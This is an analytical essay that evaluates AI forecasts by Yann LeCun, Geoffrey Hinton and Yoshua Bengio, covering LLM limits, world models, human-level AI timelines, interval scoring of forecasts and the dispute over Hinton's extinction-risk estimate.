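LeCun's numbers have changed a lot since then. At Davos in January 2025, according to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he put the optic nerves at two megabytes a second and the amount of training text several times higher than he had before. The totals for the child and the text were then both about 10¹⁴ bytes. In the September 2025 talk, PPC Land reports, the figures were 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the text. The ratio had fallen from 50 to about 1.2 in 18 months, but LeCun drew the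 same conclusion.

If a child has seen as many bytes as a language model's training text contains, LeCun's argument must be that sight teaches things text doesn't, rather than that text contains too little data. This may be true, but counting bytes can't establish it. Much of the child's visual data is repetitive, because one second of video looks much like the next, while writing is already compressed, as Fridman pointed out.

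LeCun has better evidence from robots. He said at Davos that no robot could do what a cat can do. A year later he told another Davos audience that AI could pass the bar exam and write code, but that there were still no domestic robots or "level-five self-driving cars", which can drive themselves anywhere a person could (Fortune, 2026). These gaps are real, and the table example doesn't close them, because knowing that a cup will move with the table is different from being able to carry the cup. But robots also need good hands, affordable parts and a very low accident rate, so their absence from people's homes is weaker evidence about LLMs than LeCun suggests. LeCun was wrong about the table example, but his broader claim that machines need to learn from more than text is still open.

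### Will language models be obsolete by 2030?

LeCun's third claim, made at Davos in January 2025, was that LLMs had a "shelf life" of "probably three to five years". He thought that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". The next sentence is garbled in the published transcript, but he seems to have added "at least not as the central component" of an AI system. Later in the session he dropped this qualification and said that LLMs are "not going to be with us five years from now".

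The forecast falls due between January 2028 and January 2030, so its mark is "not yet due". The milder wording is fairer to score, since old technologies rarely disappear completely. People could still argue about what counts as "central". For example, a 2029 system might combine an LLM with a separate module for physical planning, and both sides would claim to be right. One reasonable test is whether the most widely used AI assistants still rely mainly on a model that writes one token at a time.

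Nearly two years into LeCun's three-year forecast, events have so far gone against it. LLMs have become more central to the industry, which LeCun himself complained in January 2026 was "completely LLM-pilled". They could still be replaced quickly if somebody found an alternative that worked. LeCun had also said at Davos that LLMs were incapable of reasoning and complex planning, and that attempts to add these abilities amounted to bolting "some warts on them". The Navier–Stokes proof alone makes the claim about reasoning hard to defend.

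The forecast also depended on LeCun's own research at Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. He expected a completely different kind of system in three to five years "if the plan that we're working on succeeds". He left in November 2025, after Meta had decided to concentrate on LLMs, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to pursue the plan.

### AMI Labs and world models

AMI Labs works on world models. As LeCun explained to Fridman, a world model takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that follows. A robot could use one to try out actions in simulation before moving. But the world contains far too much detail to predict. If a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of the carpet about to come into view. LeCun's solution, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), ignores such details by converting its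 input into a compact representation and predicting only that representation.

World models also make errors, and Sawtell-Rickson points out that these should build up over time just as an LLM's do. LeCun would presumably answer with the method he described to Fridman in 2022, in which a machine plans several steps ahead, takes only the first step, and then plans again. Checking the world after every step stops the errors from accumulating. This is a good answer, but it relies on recovering from errors, which the compounding formula assumes an LLM can't do.

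The early results are mixed. PPC Land reports that V-JEPA, the version of JEPA that learns from video, makes much larger prediction errors when a video shows something physically impossible, which suggests it has learned some physics. But according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), studies from LeCun's own circle in late May 2026 found that current world models were still brittle.

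LeCun's AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, so he now has a large commercial stake in LLMs reaching a limit. He was already arguing that they would while working for Meta, which built LLMs, so the money doesn't explain why he holds the view, but it does give him a financial reason not to change his mind. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still telling a Paris conference in July 2026 that LLMs are useful but won't lead to real intelligence.

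LeCun has somewhat softened his claims about the limits of LLMs by allowing two large exceptions. In Seoul on 12 October 2026 he said that today's AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, "except" in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). According to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of his remarks that day, he explained that LLMs do well at tasks with predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, whereas most of the real world is much harder to predict.

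This partly fits his earlier argument at Davos that language is easy for machines because it consists of separate symbols. He had also mentioned there that AI could solve equations. But "predictable" is an odd description of a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades. A more accurate explanation is that computers can check mathematics and code, so a model can get feedback on its errors.

He also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. Thirteen months earlier, he had claimed in his slides that LLMs "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." He may still think, as he told Fridman in 2024, that fine-tuning fails on unusual prompts. But in Seoul he was arguing against calls to slow AI development, and the more optimistic half of his view supported that argument better.

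LeCun doesn't seem to have admitted being wrong about any of the three claims. He has added exceptions and moved on to harder examples, and he still holds his broader view about scaling. He told the Big Technology Podcast that there was "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". Developers now do much more than scale up LLMs, so even human-level AI built around an LLM wouldn't necessarily prove him wrong.

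## How Hinton and Bengio shortened their timelines to human-level AI

Hinton and Bengio shortened their timelines within a few months. Before 2023, both thought human-level AI was probably decades away, but by the summer of 2023 both were saying 5 to 20 years. LeCun adjusted the details of his view during the chatbot boom but kept its main point.

### Hinton's estimates

Hinton used to think AI would need 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people. In March 2023 he told CBS News that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. In early May, just after leaving Google, he gave a new range on Twitter of "five to 20 years but without much confidence". In the same post, which The Next Web quoted in *When will AGI arrive?* (2023), he acknowledged that he might be "totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking us".

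That range runs from May 2028 to May 2043. It added a lower limit to Hinton's March estimate and kept the upper limit, so he had already made his big change of mind. He gave no probability for the range, which makes the forecast hard to score. "Overtaking us" is also a higher bar than matching people on nearly all cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Time described the event both men were forecasting as AI that "outperforms humans at all tasks". Taken literally, that includes physical work such as plumbing, so the forecast wouldn't come true until robots could do that work better than people.

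In 2026 Hinton's statements became more urgent but not much more precise. Fortune (2026) quoted his guess that AI will get "much more intelligent than us", without a date. According to 凤凰网, he said on the BBC's Newsnight in September that he used to think AI might cause a catastrophe in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less. Because these figures are about catastrophe, they aren't quite comparable with his earlier ones.

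In a podcast interview on 6 October, Hinton said people might have only a year or two left to prepare regulation and safety testing, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary. A week later he told the Guardian that "we only have a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" people are creating, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In November he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, according to a paraphrase by Field (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’* that also gives no date for its arrival.

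"A couple of years" may refer to the time left to prepare for human-level AI, rather than the time until it arrives. People could have two years to prepare for something that is ten years away, if the preparations are slow or if the chance to regulate closes early. Even if the phrase means that human-level AI or something beyond it is due in October 2028, that date falls just inside the range Hinton gave in 2023. The difference matters because politicians are listening to him, and a date for superintelligence calls for different plans than a deadline for passing laws. Hinton was due to brief the European Union's 27 leaders in Dublin on 13 November, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*.

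### Bengio's estimates

Bengio was reluctant to give dates. The Next Web quotes him telling Toshie Takahashi, a professor, that he didn't find it plausible that anyone could know how many years or decades human-level AI would take. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls having thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and gives a new estimate of "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

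Hinton and Bengio gave the same range of dates, but Bengio's claim is much bolder because he gave his as a 90% interval. This means he thought there was a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive within that range, which leaves only a 10% chance for every other outcome, including progress stalling for a generation.

Bengio used the term "human-level AI" in the essay, whereas Time wrote of AI outperforming people at everything. He would probably expect the two to arrive close together. He argued that a system built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically be superhuman, because digital hardware has advantages that brains lack.

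In January 2026 Bengio described a spectrum rather than giving an interval. At the fast end, AI could perform most human tasks within five years, and at the slow end it would run into limits that nobody has seen yet, according to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026). Five years from then is January 2031, which is well inside his 2023 interval. He gave no number for the slow end and doesn't seem to have published a newer interval, so the 2023 one is still the one to score.

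### Why Hinton changed his mind

The new models' abilities impressed Hinton. In interviews he often mentioned PaLM, a 2022 Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. He had long treated that ability as a test of real understanding. In May 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that LLMs had at most about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He thought this might mean that its way of learning was better than the brain's.

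His other reason was that copies of a digital model can share what they learn. An LLM's knowledge consists of its connection strengths, which are numbers, and digital hardware calculates exactly, so a thousand machines can run identical copies of a model. Each copy processes different text and calculates how its connection strengths should change. The copies then pool these changes, so each one gains what all of them learned.

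People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. A teacher has to turn knowledge into sentences, and the pupil has to adjust his own brain until he can produce similar ones. Bengio, who credits the argument to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023, puts the capacity of speech at 39 bits a second. At that rate, a three-second sentence carries about 120 bits.

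Suppose a model has a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in total. Reading them out at the speed of speech would take

1.6 × 10¹³ / 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,000 years.

A network link that carries 100 billion bits a second would do it in 160 seconds.

Digital models can also outlive their machines, because if the hardware fails, the model can be run again on any other hardware that runs the same instructions. Hinton described this in 2023 as a kind of immortality that humans don't get, according to MIT Sloan.

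The argument is good, but the bit count has the same weakness as LeCun's comparison between a child's eyesight and an LLM's training text. Bits measure capacity rather than how much anyone learns. A short sentence such as "the bridge is out" can be very useful to a driver who already knows about bridges, and many of a model's trillion numbers may matter very little.

The ability of digital networks to copy what they learn to one another also can't explain why Hinton shortened his timeline in 2023, because engineers had already been training networks across many machines for years. He had assumed that networks would get smarter by becoming more like brains, but he came to suspect that digital networks already learned better than brains do. This is a reason to expect AI to surpass human level once it gets there. He based his forecast that it would get there in 5 to 20 years on his impression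 of the chatbots.

### Why Bengio changed his mind

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed. He hadn't expected a machine to master language so soon. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at deliberate reasoning, which researchers often call "system 2" thinking. Bengio had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredients for such reasoning. Yet GPT-4 probably had much the same design as its predecessors, with more computing power and more or better data.

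Bengio also had a second, less discussed reason. For over two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that might close the rest of the gap in reasoning. If scale could close part of the gap and he had an idea for closing the rest, his earlier estimate of "decades to centuries" no longer made sense. His forecast therefore rested partly on his own research, as did LeCun's forecast about the end of LLMs. Companies have since got models to reason well, apparently without Bengio's method, which suggests he was right that the gap could close quickly but wrong about how it would happen.

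He also called himself "wrong and short-sighted" for ignoring that people could use his research to do harm, and said he had paid too little attention to the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on that danger, and understood the argument, but kept "looking the other way".

Bengio writes that the risks seemed remote because human-level AI seemed remote. A distant date was convenient for him because he enjoyed his work, and he had little reason to question it. He accepts that he probably still has biases. These could now make his forecasts too early, since he may overcorrect for a danger he feels he ignored for years.

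Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Their agreement is still weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because they had worked together for decades and were reacting to the same few chatbots. Hinton had also published his estimate of "five to 20 years" three months before Bengio's essay, which cites Hinton's Cambridge talk.

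### Scoring an interval that is still open

Bengio's 90% interval runs from August 2028 to August 2043. If he split the remaining 10% equally, he gave about 5% to an earlier arrival and 5% to a later one or none at all. By December 2026 only three years and four months had passed, so the absence of human-level AI was very weak evidence that his forecast was right. If the early 5% is spread evenly, at 1% a year, he gave human-level AI only a 3.3% chance of arriving by then. Ruling that out raises the chance that the interval is right from 90% to 0.90 / 0.967 ≈ 93%.

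A better test of Bengio's 2023 forecast is whether the chance it gave of human-level AI arriving before August 2028 still looks right. If that chance is again spread evenly over time, the forecast implies about a 1.7% chance of arrival between now and August 2028. If he had put all of it in those last 20 months, the figure would be about 5%.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks something similar is much more likely. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg's term means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, so it could fall well short of the best human experts. That makes it an easier target than Bengio's human-level AI, and much easier than beating people at everything. But even if a system that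 met Legg's definition by then had only a one in ten chance of also meeting Bengio's, Legg's 65% would imply a 6.5% chance of human-level AI in Bengio's sense, which is more than Bengio's entire early tail.

METR reported in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which also suggests that the tail is too small. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, but it gave no arrival date. It measured speed on well-specified tasks, where AI has the clearest feedback, and work with vague goals may be improving more slowly. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the middle of Bengio's interval, early 2036, was based on progress at the 2024–25 pace, and that the pace doubled in October 2025, when about 10.3 years of progress remained. The remaining progress would then take about 5.2 years, and human-level AI would arrive around the end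 of 2030. For it to arrive before August 2028, progress would have to run at about 3.6 times the old pace.

So human-level AI could arrive before Bengio's interval begins. That would be an unusual error, because forecasters have more often expected human-level AI too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Bengio's forecast could also prove too early, if human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2043.

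Once the date is known, statisticians can use the interval score, in which lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width in years plus 20 points for every year by which it misses:

score = (upper − lower) + 20 × (years outside the interval).

If human-level AI arrives anywhere inside Bengio's interval, he scores 15. If it arrives in August 2027, a year too early, he scores 35, which is worse than the 28 a more cautious forecaster would get for saying "2 to 30 years". His old view would score far worse in most cases. If "decades to centuries" means 20 to 200 years from 2023, an arrival in 2033 would give it 180 + 20 × 10 = 380, though this is a little harsh because Bengio never called that range a 90% interval. One miss wouldn't show that he is badly calibrated, since one in ten good 90% intervals should miss.

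### Revisions in one direction

Every change that Hinton and Bengio have made to their timelines since 2022 seems to have been towards earlier dates. A forecaster who has taken full account of the evidence shouldn't be able to tell which way the next revision will go. If Hinton had known in 2022 that by spring he would be saying "20 years or less", he should have said it in 2022. In mathematical terms, the average of the estimates a forecaster might give next should equal the present one:

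E[next estimate | what is known now] = present estimate.

Several revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster reacts too little to each piece of evidence.

They don't prove it, because Hinton has made perhaps two real revisions, one in early 2023 and one by autumn 2026, and two random revisions would go in the same direction half the time. Some apparent revisions also reflect only the passing of time. "5 to 20 years" in May 2023 and "2 to 17 years" in May 2026 both mean 2028 to 2043. The rule also allows many small revisions in one direction if a rare large one in the other direction balances them. And a good forecaster should make a large revision after a surprise.

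The better evidence that Hinton and Bengio were slow to shorten their timelines is that other people already had shorter ones. In 2017 the inventor Ray Kurzweil was forecasting human-level intelligence by 2029, while Hinton and Bengio still expected it to take decades. Kurzweil may turn out to be wrong, but since 2023 both men have moved closer to his date. Still, it would be a mistake to correct for this by subtracting a few years from all of Hinton's forecasts, because his radiology forecast was too early.

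### LeCun's dates

LeCun also prefers "human-level" to "AGI". His dates are closer to Hinton's and Bengio's than his reputation suggests. In March 2024 he told Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, so March 2034 at the earliest. In October 2024 he wrote on X that it wouldn't happen in the next year or two. He said it would take several years, if not a decade, and could take much longer, as things in AI usually do.

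He was right about those two years. The rest of his forecast is still unresolved, and a decade from October 2024 falls near the middle of Bengio's interval. LeCun disagrees with Bengio much more about how to build human-level AI, and how dangerous it would be, than about when it might come. LeCun's March 2024 forecast of "at least a decade" is easier to test against Bengio's, because it would be wrong if human-level AI arrived between August 2028 and March 2034, which is within Bengio's interval.

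### Hinton's extinction estimate and the dispute with Jensen Huang

Hinton also sees a 10% to 20% risk that AI will drive humans extinct within the next few decades. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked this figure on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. Constantin reports that Huang said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Huang as adding that the estimate was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions were "hurtful" because they could scare young people away from college.

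The claim that all Hinton's predictions were wrong is false, because the forecast he made with LeCun and Bengio in 2015, that deep learning would soon have a large impact on language understanding, came true on time. Huang seems to have been thinking of Hinton's forecast about radiologists, since he objected to both that and the one about extinction, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of the interview. He is right about radiology, which also offers some support for his worry about students. But a wrong forecast about hospital jobs is weak evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence. Huang also sold the chips that AI companies run on, so he had a lot to lose if Hinton's warnings led governments to slow those companies down.

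Huang has a stronger case when he calls the number unscientific, and Hinton largely agrees. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". On Newsnight, Hinton said that 10% seemed reasonable and 1% would be silly, but that nobody knew how to work out the probability. Reports also differ on which event the number refers to, with Scribner describing it as societal collapse and Constantin as extinction.

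Hinton replied in the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. He is right that a 10% risk can be a good reason to act even though the bad outcome will probably not happen. The comparison is less helpful on what to do, because Hinton said in the October podcast that AI development can't really stop and that people shouldn't reject AI because of the risk. He wants companies to prove that their models are safe before release, as drug makers must.

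One outcome can't settle who was right about the probability of human extinction. Hinton's own figure gives humanity an 80% to 90% chance of surviving, so survival wouldn't make him wrong and would barely count against him. Someone who had put the risk at 1% would have given survival a 99% chance, while Hinton's lower risk estimate of 10% gives it 90%. Survival would therefore favour that person by odds of only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 / 0.90). Scorers can usually get round this problem by collecting hundreds of forecasts and checking whether about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance happened. They can't do this for human extinction, because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecast.

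Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). He will very probably look right, but he probably would even if Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% risk over 30 years were correct. Spread evenly, that risk comes to only about 1% or 2% before 2030.
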